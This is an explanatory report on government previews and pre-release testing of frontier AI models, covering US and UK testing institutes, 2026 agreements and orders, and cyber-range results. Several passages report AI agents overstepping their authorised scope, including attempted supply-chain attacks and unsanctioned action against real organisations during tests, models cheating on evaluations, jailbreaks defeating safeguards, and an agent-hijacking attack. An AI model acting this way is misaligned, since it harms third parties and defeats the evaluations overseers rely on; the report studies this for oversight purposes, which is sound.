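# Government previews of highly capable AI models before broad release

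## What is a government preview, and where did the practice come from?

At the US government's request, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, launched its GPT-5.6 models to only about 20 companies on 26 June 2026, as Axios reported in *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Ordinary customers got access thirteen days later, on 9 July, according to a notice on OpenAI's forum, *Introducing GPT-5.6 series*.

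That launch was one form of government preview. The term covers any arrangement that gives a government information about an AI model, access to it, or a say over its first users before the developer releases it broadly. Previews concern frontier models, which are among the most capable in existence when a developer builds them. Broad release, which companies also call general availability, is the point at which any ordinary customer can use the model. Before that point, a developer may run a limited preview, in which only selected customers have access. Companies and officials often call these customers trusted partners, particularly when the purpose of early access is to let them find and fix security flaws ahead of everyone else. A staged release also widens access in steps, but the developer normally decides the steps itself.

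Officials want to see frontier models early because much of what these models can do is dual use. A model that finds a flaw in a hospital's software can help an engineer fix it or a criminal exploit it. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the launch post for the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI judged the model better at helping people find and fix such flaws than at reliably carrying out an attack from start to finish. A preview lets officials hear a developer's assessment of its own model, and sometimes check it, while the developer can still make changes.

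### Four arrangements, and who can refuse

Schwartz, Palazzolo and Efrati, who first reported the GPT-5.6 story for The Information, described growing confusion in the industry over the government's wish to review new models. Some of the confusion is over terms. Reports in 2026 used "preview", "review" and "approval" for at least four arrangements, which differ most in who can block a release: a briefing, access for testing, a launch to customers the government knows of or approves, and a licence.

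In a briefing, the developer describes or demonstrates an upcoming model to officials. In April 2026, OpenAI demonstrated GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model for security work, to about 50 cyber defence staff from across the federal government at an event in Washington, according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026). OpenAI had begun rolling the model out the week before, to vetted customers only. Government staff who wanted to use it afterwards had to apply through the same vetting as commercial customers, so OpenAI could refuse an agency access. OpenAI also spent about a month previewing GPT-5.6 to the government, Axios reported, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, met White House officials in early June. The developer chooses what to show in a briefing and can decline to hold one. Officials can object, but they cannot withhold permission, because the developer has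 not asked for it.

Testing access goes further, because government staff run the model themselves. This is usually called pre-deployment testing, meaning evaluation of a model before the public can use it. The developer can refuse, since no federal law requires a company to provide a model for testing. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) listed mandatory testing before release among the proposed measures Congress might consider. Testers can report whatever they find, but the developer can still release the model.

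GPT-5.6 launched to a limited group of customers, and accounts differ on whether the government approved them or only knew who they were. OpenAI wrote that it was starting with partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". Axios wrote that the government had approved the participants. Altman also told his staff in a memo that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis", according to a report by The Information quoted in The Decoder.

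*OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, a Fortune article by Roytburg and Nolan (2026), comes closest to describing the procedure. OpenAI told the reporters that it shared names and the government gave feedback. That fits either account, because officials may have been able to strike names from the list, which would make it an approval list, or they may only have read it, in which case OpenAI merely notified them. OpenAI's post and the reports in Axios and Fortune mention no customer whom officials turned down, so it is hard to know how much the feedback mattered. Altman's memo is probably the better guide, since he was telling his own employees what to expect and had little reason to exaggerate the government's part.

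The developer can formally refuse the whole arrangement, and OpenAI described its own participation as voluntary, though the government can in practice refuse a particular customer. The timing makes the developer's choice look less free. Roytburg and Nolan recounted that earlier in June the Commerce Department had imposed export controls that forced Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, to cut off foreign access to two of its top models. A company that has just seen this happen to a competitor will think hard before it turns down a request from the same administration.

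A licensing requirement makes release unlawful unless an official approves it, so an official can block a release by doing nothing. The United States has no such requirement for AI models. Executive Order 14409, which President Donald Trump signed on 2 June 2026, set out a voluntary framework for early access. Section 3(c) of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), rules out reading that part of the order as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

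Critics think Washington built a licensing regime anyway. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, told Fortune that the government was turning existing legal powers into "effectively a backdoor licensing regime". Dean Ball, who once advised the Trump administration on AI, called the regime "informal" and complained that it had no consistent rules. The licensing label overstates the law, since OpenAI would have broken no licensing rule by releasing GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, but it seems close to right about the pressure on the company. A real licence would treat the developer better in one respect, because a licensing statute would normally come with published criteria and some route of appeal. The critics whom Roytburg and Nolan cited objected that the GPT-5.6 arrangement had neither.

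### From voluntary promises to joint tests

Testing access has the longest American history of the four arrangements. It began in July 2023, when seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, one of which was to test their systems before release, partly with outside experts. In November 2023, governments and leading developers met at Bletchley Park in England for the first international AI safety summit and agreed that governments had a role in testing the next generation of models, both before and after release. That same month, Vice President Kamala Harris announced a US AI Safety Institute (NIST, 2024).

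The new institute was housed in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. That choice still matters because NIST does measurement work and writes voluntary standards but does not regulate, so the institute had no power over product launches.

For a little over a year there was a compulsory element as well. President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, relied on the Defense Production Act, a statute from 1950 that lets a president direct industry for national defence. Section 4.2 of the order, which GovInfo reproduces, told the Secretary of Commerce to require regular reports from companies that were developing, or meant to develop, potential "dual-use foundation models". The companies had to report three kinds of thing:

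- their training activities, current and planned, and how they protected the training process from sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and how they guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a model do harm, together with whatever the company had done about the results.

Until NIST wrote guidance on red-teaming, the reports had to include any tests the company had run on a few named dangers, including whether a model could help non-state actors with biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, or replicate itself. The duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than 10²³ if trained mainly on biological sequence data, until the Secretary set a different threshold.

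This was a compulsory briefing, in the terms used above. Developers had to report their own tests, but officials received only documents, not the model, and developers did not have to wait for an answer before release. Trump ended the requirement on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, with Executive Order 14148, which rescinded Biden's order, according to the Congressional Research Service. Seventeen months later, Trump signed his own order on early access. CIO Dive described it as a striking about-face, noting that his administration had called the earlier requirement overly burdensome.

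Voluntary arrangements lasted longer than compulsory ones. On 29 August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute announced separate memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the memoranda set up a framework for the institute to receive major new models "prior to and following their public release". The institute and the companies would also jointly research how to measure and reduce risks, and the institute planned to work with its British counterpart to give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described the memoranda as not legally binding.

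The UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute, or UK AISI) had already tested a near-final version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024, and had shared its results with its US counterpart. When Anthropic prepared an upgraded version that autumn, the two institutes tested it in parallel. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024) noted that the two had never before published results from parallel pre-release tests of a model.

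The technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) shows what such a preview involves. Staff at the two institutes had access to the model for a limited period. They first ran trial versions of their tests on a practice set of tasks, checked the results by hand for faults that might be holding the model back, and adjusted the prompts and software. Then they ran the full set and wrote up their findings. The tests covered biology, cyber capabilities, software and AI development, and the strength of the safeguards meant to stop the model from helping with harmful requests.

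In the cyber tests, the new model performed much like models already on the market. It solved 32.5 percent of the 40 public security challenges the American testers gave it, while the best older model they compared it with solved 35 percent, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. The new model solved 36 percent of the British institute's easier tasks, which the institute calls "apprentice" level, and the best older model solved 29 percent. NIST warned that small differences could fall within the margin of error.

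The American testers found that publicly available jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards, worked in most cases. The British testers used private jailbreaks as well as public ones, and could also get past the safeguards routinely. The institutes shared their findings with Anthropic before it released the model on 22 October 2024. Earlier research had found the same weakness in other companies' models, and this one was not much more capable than its rivals, so the decision to release it was less damning than it may sound. Still, the case shows that the institutes could only pass a bad result on to the developer.

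In their report, US AISI and UK AISI asked readers not to take the results as an indication of whether the model "is safe or appropriate for release". They had tested only a few narrow domains, on a version that might differ from later ones. They also expected real users to find further ways to improve the model's performance and bypass its safeguards. Readers outside the company got the report on 19 November, four weeks after the model went on sale. UK AISI did not publish its findings on biology.

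The second joint test, of OpenAI's o1, followed in December 2024 with no safeguard tests among its published domains. The American and British institutes got opposite results on cyber tasks. o1 solved 45 percent of the 40 challenges in the American set, against 35 percent for the best older model, including three cryptography problems that no other model had solved. On the British apprentice-level tasks it scored lower than the best older model, at 36 percent against 46 percent. The difference may come from the tasks or from the model. NIST disclosed in *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* that the version tested had trouble using software tools and formatting its output, which the testers had to work around, and that a version better tuned for tools might have scored higher. Governments that test a model early are testing an unfinished product, and in this case that plausibly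 affected the score.

Other government agencies also helped the American institute test o1. Specialists from the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence and defends national security systems, and from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped with the cyber tests. The National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security supplied experts for the biology tests. A month earlier, the institute had created a standing body for this kind of cooperation, the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. Defense One's *NIST sets up new task force on AI and national security* (2024) listed the Pentagon and the Energy Department's national laboratories among its members. MeriTalk reported that the taskforce covered nuclear and radiological security, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and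 conventional military capabilities, among other subjects.

### The change to CAISI

In June 2025 Trump's Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping the word "safety" from its name. He presented the change as a break with the past, complaining in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* that officials had spent too long passing off censorship and regulation as "national security". The center changed its name again, to CAISSI, in autumn 2026.

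The list of tasks below his quotation suggests more continuity. CAISI would make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would work with the defence and intelligence agencies on methods. The main additions were assessing adversaries' AI systems, checking them for backdoors and following the state of international competition. CAISI would also argue abroad against foreign regulation of American technology, an unusual task for a testing laboratory. A year later, Tom's Hardware, in *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, found the core function largely unchanged. The evidence supports this, since the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic survived the change of president, the change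 of name and much hostile rhetoric.

### The agreements of May 2026

By spring 2026 the administration had a new reason to care about testing. Anthropic had built Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking ability, and had withheld it from the public because of the cyber risks. MeriTalk reported that the company had confirmed it was discussing the model with US officials. On 4 May, the press reported that the White House was considering a mandatory review of AI models before release.

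The next day CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. It had also renegotiated the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit Lutnick's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. The only public information about the terms is a few paragraphs in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, and some of those terms go well beyond what NIST described in 2024.

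Under the same basic terms, CAISI can evaluate models before the public can use them and continue studying them after release. The later study deserves more attention than it usually gets, because users keep finding new ways to get more out of a model, and a test just before release covers only the methods the testers knew at the time.

NIST says developers also "frequently" give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, which implies that they sometimes do not. An ordinary version will refuse many dangerous requests, and a refusal does not show whether the model could have carried them out. The 2024 results show why testers need to know this. If outsiders can routinely get past the safeguards, attackers can use the abilities behind them, so those abilities are what testers should measure.

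The agreements also support testing in classified environments, whereas Lutnick's 2025 statement had given CAISI the lead only in unclassified evaluations. Some questions can hardly be tested any other way. For example, checking whether a model's advice on a nuclear weapon is any good requires comparing it with secret information held by people at the Energy Department's laboratories or the Pentagon. Under the agreements, these experts and other evaluators from across government may take part in the tests and regularly give feedback through the TRAINS taskforce, which had participants from more than ten agencies by May 2026, according to NIST.

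CAISI said it had conducted more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased state-of-the-art models. The figure is large compared with the two joint reports of 2024, but it is hard to interpret. In its announcement, NIST did not specify how many evaluations took place before release, name the models or report the findings. The total also doesn't show how thorough the evaluations were.

### What the agreements leave out

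Nothing that NIST has made public gives CAISI the power to stop a release. NIST describes the purpose as sharing information, "driving voluntary product improvements" and making sure that the government understands what the models can do. If CAISI found that a model could break into a power company's network, it could tell the developer and the rest of the government, but the developer would decide what to do. The warning might still carry great force, because other parts of the government do have legal powers and the developer would be embarrassed to be seen ignoring it.

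The full texts of the agreements do not appear to be public, so outsiders cannot check whether developers must hand over every major model, or do so a fixed number of days before launch. NIST's two announcements summarise the agreements. AI CERTs, a certification company, wrote that the exact text of the 2024 memoranda remained undisclosed. This is weak evidence that the texts are unpublished, though nothing in the official announcements contradicts it. The Congressional Research Service criticised the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for not providing for public transparency about testing and for not including all frontier companies.

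The May agreements partly closed the second gap. The Decoder, in *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*, counted five major labs taking part, and Tom's Hardware said that every major American frontier lab now did. Whether that is true depends on whether Meta, which also trains large models but was not among the five, counts as major.

CAISI had no permanent basis in law. Some lawmakers had drafted bills to give it one, but none had passed, as Tom's Hardware noted in May 2026. An executive order and a Commerce Secretary had shaped the centre, and a later order or secretary could change it.

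Seven weeks after the May announcement, the administration decided that it wanted GPT-5.6 to reach customers slowly. CAISI's agreement with OpenAI was of limited use for this because it covered access for testing and, as far as outsiders can tell, contained nothing about customers. Quartz (2026) reported that the request for a slow release came instead from the Office of Science and Technology Policy and the Office of the National Cyber Director, both of which are part of the White House.

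## What do government testers look for, and how do they test?

Government testers mainly check a new model for skill at cyber attacks, the ability to give useful help with biological or chemical weapons, weak safeguards, and unauthorised actions. Most of the detailed public evidence comes from UK AISI, which has published scores and test designs for several recent models. CAISI has released far less about its evaluations.

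### Cyber attack

For a release decision, testers mainly need to establish how much of an attack the model can carry out without an expert. Criminals can already look up well-known flaws, so a model that explains one adds little. But a model that can turn a foothold in a company's network into control of it would let unskilled people mount serious attacks and skilled attackers take on many more targets at once.

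Developers also have their own thresholds for this. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, a successor to GPT-5.6, was the first model to reach the level that OpenAI calls Critical. Given suitable tools and access, a model at this level needs no step-by-step human guidance to discover flaws that nobody knew about in a wide range of well-defended systems, or to work out how to exploit them.

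A developer can find out whether its model breaks into a test network, but it knows much less about how many real networks are equally weak. Governments have some of that information. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), thought it possible and "perhaps likely" that the newest models could compromise some British company networks unaided. He based this on the security practices that the NCSC commonly encounters. Intelligence agencies may also know which flaws hostile states are already using and which utilities they have broken into. Some of this knowledge is too sensitive to share with a company, and the American framework of June 2026 relies on a classified NSA benchmark.

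### Biological and chemical weapons

Nobody can test directly whether a model would help a novice make a weapon, so testers use substitutes, such as questions about science and laboratory work. UK AISI studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years, in fields including chemistry and biology, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reported in December 2025 that AISI had found some of those systems beat PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge and brought higher-level laboratory expertise within reach of laypeople.

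The laboratory finding probably matters more for a release. Textbooks have long contained most of the knowledge, but people who had them still failed because practical work goes wrong in ways that books don't cover. A model that can work out why an experiment failed helps more with those problems than one that scores well on exams.

Classified information is particularly useful here. Officials may know from past cases which steps a terrorist group failed at, while a company's biologists have to guess. A model's average score overstates the danger if the model is excellent at everything except those steps, and understates it if the model is mediocre overall but good at them.

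UK AISI has also begun to test for less direct help. In October 2026, it described on its *Blog* an experiment testing whether coding agents (AI systems that write and run software by themselves) could re-create published biological AI tools from limited information. Some developers let only vetted scientists use such tools, but this vetting is less effective if a general-purpose model can rebuild a tool from the published paper.

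Very little about weapons testing is made public, presumably because a detailed account of where a model helps with weapons would be useful to people trying to build them. This can mislead readers into thinking that weapons testing is a lower priority than cyber testing. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, its published report on the model's capabilities, tests and safeguards, spends about eleven pages on biological and chemical capabilities, the same as on cyber.

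### Weak safeguards

A safeguard test measures how hard it is to get forbidden help from the version of the model that customers will use. Testers worry most about a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on many different harmful requests, because once one person finds it, others can copy it.

UK AISI found a way past the safeguards of every system it had tested by December 2025, Computer Weekly reported, so a pass-or-fail result would not distinguish between them. The time its staff needed to find a universal jailbreak is more informative. It rose from minutes on early models to several hours on later ones. Several hours of expert work will deter a casual attacker, but it is not much of an obstacle for a criminal group or a foreign intelligence service. The time may also fall again, because in February 2026 the institute introduced an automated technique that generates universal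 jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

A government's advantage in testing safeguards comes more from access to several companies at once than from secret information. Testers who have broken one developer's safeguards can try the same method on a rival's model before release. The rival may not know of the method, since companies have little reason to publish the weaknesses of their own products.

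### Unauthorised action by the model

An AI agent acts without authorisation when it does something that neither its user nor its operator allowed, such as breaking into a system outside the limits of its task. This can cause harm even if the customer is honest and the safeguards against misuse work perfectly.

UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra for this in September 2026. Its researchers gave Astra hard security challenges in which earlier attempts had already failed and an internet connection seemed to be available by accident, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Other AI models simulated the results of all Astra's actions, so no real network was at risk. Astra engaged in unauthorized supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people will install, more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

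Earlier that month, OpenAI had reported more favourable results. It wrote that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope, and drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own coding tasks. Socket pointed out that, even in OpenAI's data, Astra drew more flags than its predecessor for searching for login credentials. OpenAI's and UK AISI's findings can both be true, because OpenAI simulated its staff's everyday work, while UK AISI built a situation that gave the model a reason to misbehave and an apparent opportunity. Anyone deciding on a release would want both kinds of test, because most customers will use the model for ordinary work, but a few will leave it stuck on a hard problem with an open internet connection.

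A routine cyber evaluation that UK AISI began on 25 July 2026 went wrong. Agents had to break into three connected simulated environments and retrieve a "flag", a hidden piece of text that proves success. The instructions listed the networks the agents could attack and named several systems they could not. According to OpenAI, the institute told it on 3 August that some agents had gone beyond those limits. The institute had identified 19 events, two involving GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involving another company's models.

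UK AISI described what appears to be the same incident more bluntly in its own notice, saying that agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". In October the institute examined why Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, had pursued a supply-chain attack. The episode is awkward for a government tester because its own test caused harm, but it also produced evidence about two companies' models that no simulation could have matched. The institute has since described changes to its evaluation security and said that work remains.

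For this target, a government tester's advantage is that it has no product to launch and can put rival models through the same scenario. Classified knowledge helps little. UK AISI also tests the monitoring systems that companies use internally to catch misbehaving agents. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 has a section on the institute's tests of "monitorability", meaning how well an observer can detect misbehaviour from a model's written reasoning and actions.

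### Why capability and safeguards need separate tests

When a model refuses a task, testers can't tell whether it could have completed the task. They therefore measure ability on a version with the safeguards reduced or removed, then test the safeguards on the version meant for customers.

GPT-6 Astra shows how a single combined test could mislead. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests on the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent. Astra was also more capable at cyberattacks, so each jailbreak that worked would be more useful to whoever found it. Someone who tested only the finished product might have missed this and concluded that Astra was the less dangerous model.

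Results from ability tests can also stay valid longer than results from safeguard tests. A model's abilities are stored in its weights, so someone who stole the weights could use those abilities without any safeguards. A safeguard result applies only to the configuration tested, which the developer can strengthen or weaken in an afternoon. Testers therefore need to repeat the safeguard tests when the developer adds a new filter, and both kinds of test after further training.

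Neither result is enough on its own to decide whether a model should be released. Safeguards as weak as those of the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024 would matter far more on a model with Astra's abilities.

### GPT-5.5 from first access to retest

UK AISI's work on GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from spring 2026, covers most of the steps in a government test.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 system card has separate sections on cyber tests by CAISI and by UK AISI. Testing begins with access to a version of the model, and testers have to record exactly which version they receive, because the developer may still be training the model. UK AISI, for example, later received a newer checkpoint of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview (a saved state from further along in development) and got noticeably better results from it.

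According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the institute used its capability tests to measure what the model could do rather than what it would agree to do, and cautioned that the results do not necessarily reflect what ordinary users can get from it.

The next step is elicitation, which means drawing out the most a model can do through prompts, tools and computing time. Testers connect the model to a scaffold, which is software that lets it run commands, read the results and continue. They also set a budget in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The budget can change the result a lot. For the trend figures in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI capped each narrow task at 2.5 million tokens so that it could compare new models with old ones. Under that cap, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest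 tasks on every attempt. Without the cap, it also solved the sixth on every attempt. AISI acknowledged that the cap and its simple scaffold understate what models can do, and no tester can be sure of having found the maximum.

The institute then scored the model on 95 narrow tasks in four tiers of difficulty, the hardest of them expert level. Each task has a checkable answer, usually a flag that the model can reach only by exploiting a weakness. Digital Watch reported that GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4 percent on the expert tasks, Mythos Preview 68.6 percent and GPT-5.4 52.4 percent. The gap between the top two is too small to rank them with confidence. The institute's earlier post on Mythos Preview had reported a 73 percent success rate on expert tasks, which would put it ahead of GPT-5.5.

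Automatic scoring can also count cheating as success. In July 2026 UK AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that gets the flag through a shortcut the designers overlooked has not shown the skill the task was meant to measure, so staff have to read records of what the model did. Since one long attempt can run to tens of millions of tokens, the institute has built software to help staff decide which parts to read.

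Finally, the testers reported to the developer. UK AISI found a weakness in GPT-5.5's safeguards and OpenAI updated them, but the institute did not verify the final fix, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. This matters because a fix can block the exact prompts in the testers' report while the underlying method still works. The best way to check is to have the people who found the method test it again.

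CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on the user's behalf, for ways an outsider could turn it against the user. The testers found two new security flaws, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Under certain circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have controlled the computer systems the agent could reach in a session and impersonated the user on other websites.

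The CAISI team at first thought other protections made the flaws useless to attackers. It then combined the flaws with an agent hijacking attack, in which an attacker plants instructions that take over the agent, and this worked about half the time. A specialist in conventional software security might have stopped at the first conclusion. OpenAI presented the collaboration as an example of quick feedback that resolved such flaws and made a widely used product safer.

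The timing weakens the case as an argument for previews. CAISI used its early access to ChatGPT Agent to learn how the system worked, but it attacked the product after release, when customers were already using it and the flaws were unfixed. Early access may still have sped up the discovery, as OpenAI's account suggests.

Developers do much of the retesting themselves. OpenAI ran regression tests on Astra, retrying the jailbreaks from earlier test periods to make sure they no longer worked. For GPT-5.6, it used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on a standard AI chip to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, and it continued testing the safeguards during the limited preview. A government team is unlikely to match that volume, but it can contribute methods the company had not thought of.

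### UK AISI's cyber ranges

Narrow tasks test one skill at a time, but a real intrusion needs many skills in the right order. UK AISI therefore also uses cyber ranges, simulated computer networks where it can measure a model's ability to attack or defend.

The institute's best-known range, The Last Ones, is a corporate network of about 20 machines in four sections. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control. The model starts with access to the network. The institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack.

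Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. On average it completed 22 of the 32 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. Each attempt had a budget of 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached that limit.

The later version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10. The later Mythos also finished 3 of 10 attempts on Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial control systems, which no model had completed before. The earlier version had got stuck in the range's office network before reaching the industrial part, so its failure was weak evidence of how well it could attack industrial equipment.

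Both ranges were easy targets in that nobody was defending them and a model could set off any number of alarms without penalty. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access, but the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

The institute responded with a harder range called Zero Energy. It built the range with SpecterOps, an American security company, and the NCSC helped review the security design, Help Net Security reported. The range represents a company doing sensitive commercial research, with separate corporate, management and research systems. Encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated workstation for administrators and automated protection on the machines make an intruder's work harder. Most importantly, the designers planted no route through it, whereas on The Last Ones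 a model had to find a path that that range's designers knew existed.

The press reported on 1 and 2 December 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra finished all 12 attempts in UK AISI's testing, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never finished. GPT-6 Astra finished 11, and an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short its twelfth, according to Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

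The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reported that the range had taken five months to design, build and secure, and that a model solved it the first time the institute used it. The article said GPT-6.2 Astra needed just over five hours, but that was its fastest attempt. Its median time was 15.4 hours and its median cost was $168. For GPT-6 Astra, the medians were 42.6 hours and $429, which is still less than a security consultant charges for a day.

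The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. The models' safeguards were switched off, they faced no human security team, and one of the standard Windows protections was off for technical reasons. The network was small and had none of the cloud services that most organisations use. A configuration error also let the models reach protected internal systems that they should have had to work towards, although they still had no login credentials. Mathur quoted the institute's admission that the models had in effect started "from a position of assumed compromise".

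UK AISI nonetheless called the results "a floor, not a ceiling", since better scaffolds, larger budgets or a human partner could improve them. That fairly describes what the models can do on this range, but it would be wrong to apply it to real companies, where a live security team might notice an intruder long before the fifteenth hour. The error weakens the evidence about getting in from outside more than the evidence about what the models do once inside. The institute plans to test the two starting points separately.

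OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The institute published its results two weeks later. It is unclear whether the runs took place before the model's release or what OpenAI knew of them at that time.

### How much ten attempts can show

A model's behaviour varies from one attempt to the next, so 3 successes in 10 is only an estimate of its underlying success rate. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for proportions from small samples, gives a range of plausible rates. For an observed proportion *p* in *n* attempts, its two ends are

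(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *z* is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. With *p* = 0.3 and *n* = 10, the midpoint is 0.356 and the half-width is 0.248, so the interval runs from about 11 to 60 percent. If testers repeated the whole exercise many times, intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate about 95 percent of the time. The simpler textbook formula works badly here. For 12 successes in 12 it gives an interval of zero width, as if a dozen attempts had proved that the model never fails.

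| Range | Model | Attempts finished | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 74–100% |
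| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 76–100% |

Three successes are enough to show that a model can do the task. That may be most of what officials need to know for a release decision, since an attacker can try again. If the true success rate is 30 percent, ten independent attempts have a 97 percent chance of at least one success. Even at 11 percent, the bottom of the interval, the chance is about two in three. The attacker's odds would be worse against a defended network, because a failed attempt can alert the defenders.

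Ten attempts are too few to rank models reliably. The intervals for the two versions of Mythos Preview overlap from 31 to 60 percent. If the versions were equally good, a gap at least this wide would occur by chance about 37 percent of the time, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard method for comparing small counts. The later version is probably better, but the main evidence is that it also finished Cooling Tower, where the earlier one had failed. GPT-5.5 scored 2 of 10 on The Last Ones in Digital Watch's account of the first results and 3 of 10 in the institute's later post, a difference that hardly matters with so few attempts.

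Testers would need about 42 attempts with each version to have an 80 percent chance of telling a 30 percent success rate from a 60 percent one. At the median price of a GPT-6.2 Astra attempt on Zero Energy, that would cost roughly $7,000 per version. Cost need not prevent such testing, but testers might run out of time if a developer gives them the model shortly before launch. They can also learn more from each attempt by counting completed steps, since a model that stops at step 30 has done far better than one that stops at step 5.

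Repeated failures also need careful interpretation. A model that fails ten times out of ten could still have a true success rate of up to 28 percent. Help Net Security and Mathur reported that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, without saying how many attempts it made. The upper limit on its success rate would be 24 percent after 12 failures and 56 percent after three.

All of these intervals cover only chance variation within one test. Ten attempts on The Last Ones all use the same 20 machines, so they reveal little about how a model would do on a network with a different layout. Extra attempts also don't correct a design mistake, such as the configuration error in Zero Energy that gave the Astra models the same head start every time.

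## What does the American executive order of June 2026 set up?

Under Executive Order 14409, AI developers can voluntarily give the US government access to models with advanced hacking abilities before outside customers get them. The order also created a clearinghouse for the software flaws that such models find. President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026, twelve days after calling off the signing of an almost identical draft.

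### The draft Trump turned down

The leaked draft, which appears in full in Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, allowed the government up to 90 days of early access, while the signed order allows up to 30. Little else in the section on frontier models changed, though the signed version added the Commerce Secretary to the officials whom the agencies must consult. The draft was also voluntary and contained an identical clause ruling out a mandatory licence, so Trump was not rejecting a compulsory scheme.

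Trump told reporters on 21 May that he disliked "certain aspects" of the order and did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. Politico gave two other explanations, according to Gizmodo: the heads of the top AI companies could not attend the ceremony, and David Sacks, the administration's AI czar, had taken the industry's concerns to Trump the night before. Sacks reportedly argued that companies were already cooperating, that a federal review could slow innovation, and that a voluntary review might one day become mandatory.

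Cutting the period to 30 days partly addressed the complaint about delay. The fear of a mandatory review was harder to address, because the draft already included a statement that it did not create one, and any later president could remove that statement.

### A classified threshold

Section 3 of the order assigned the work to the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency that defends federal networks and helps protect infrastructure. They had 60 days, until 1 August.

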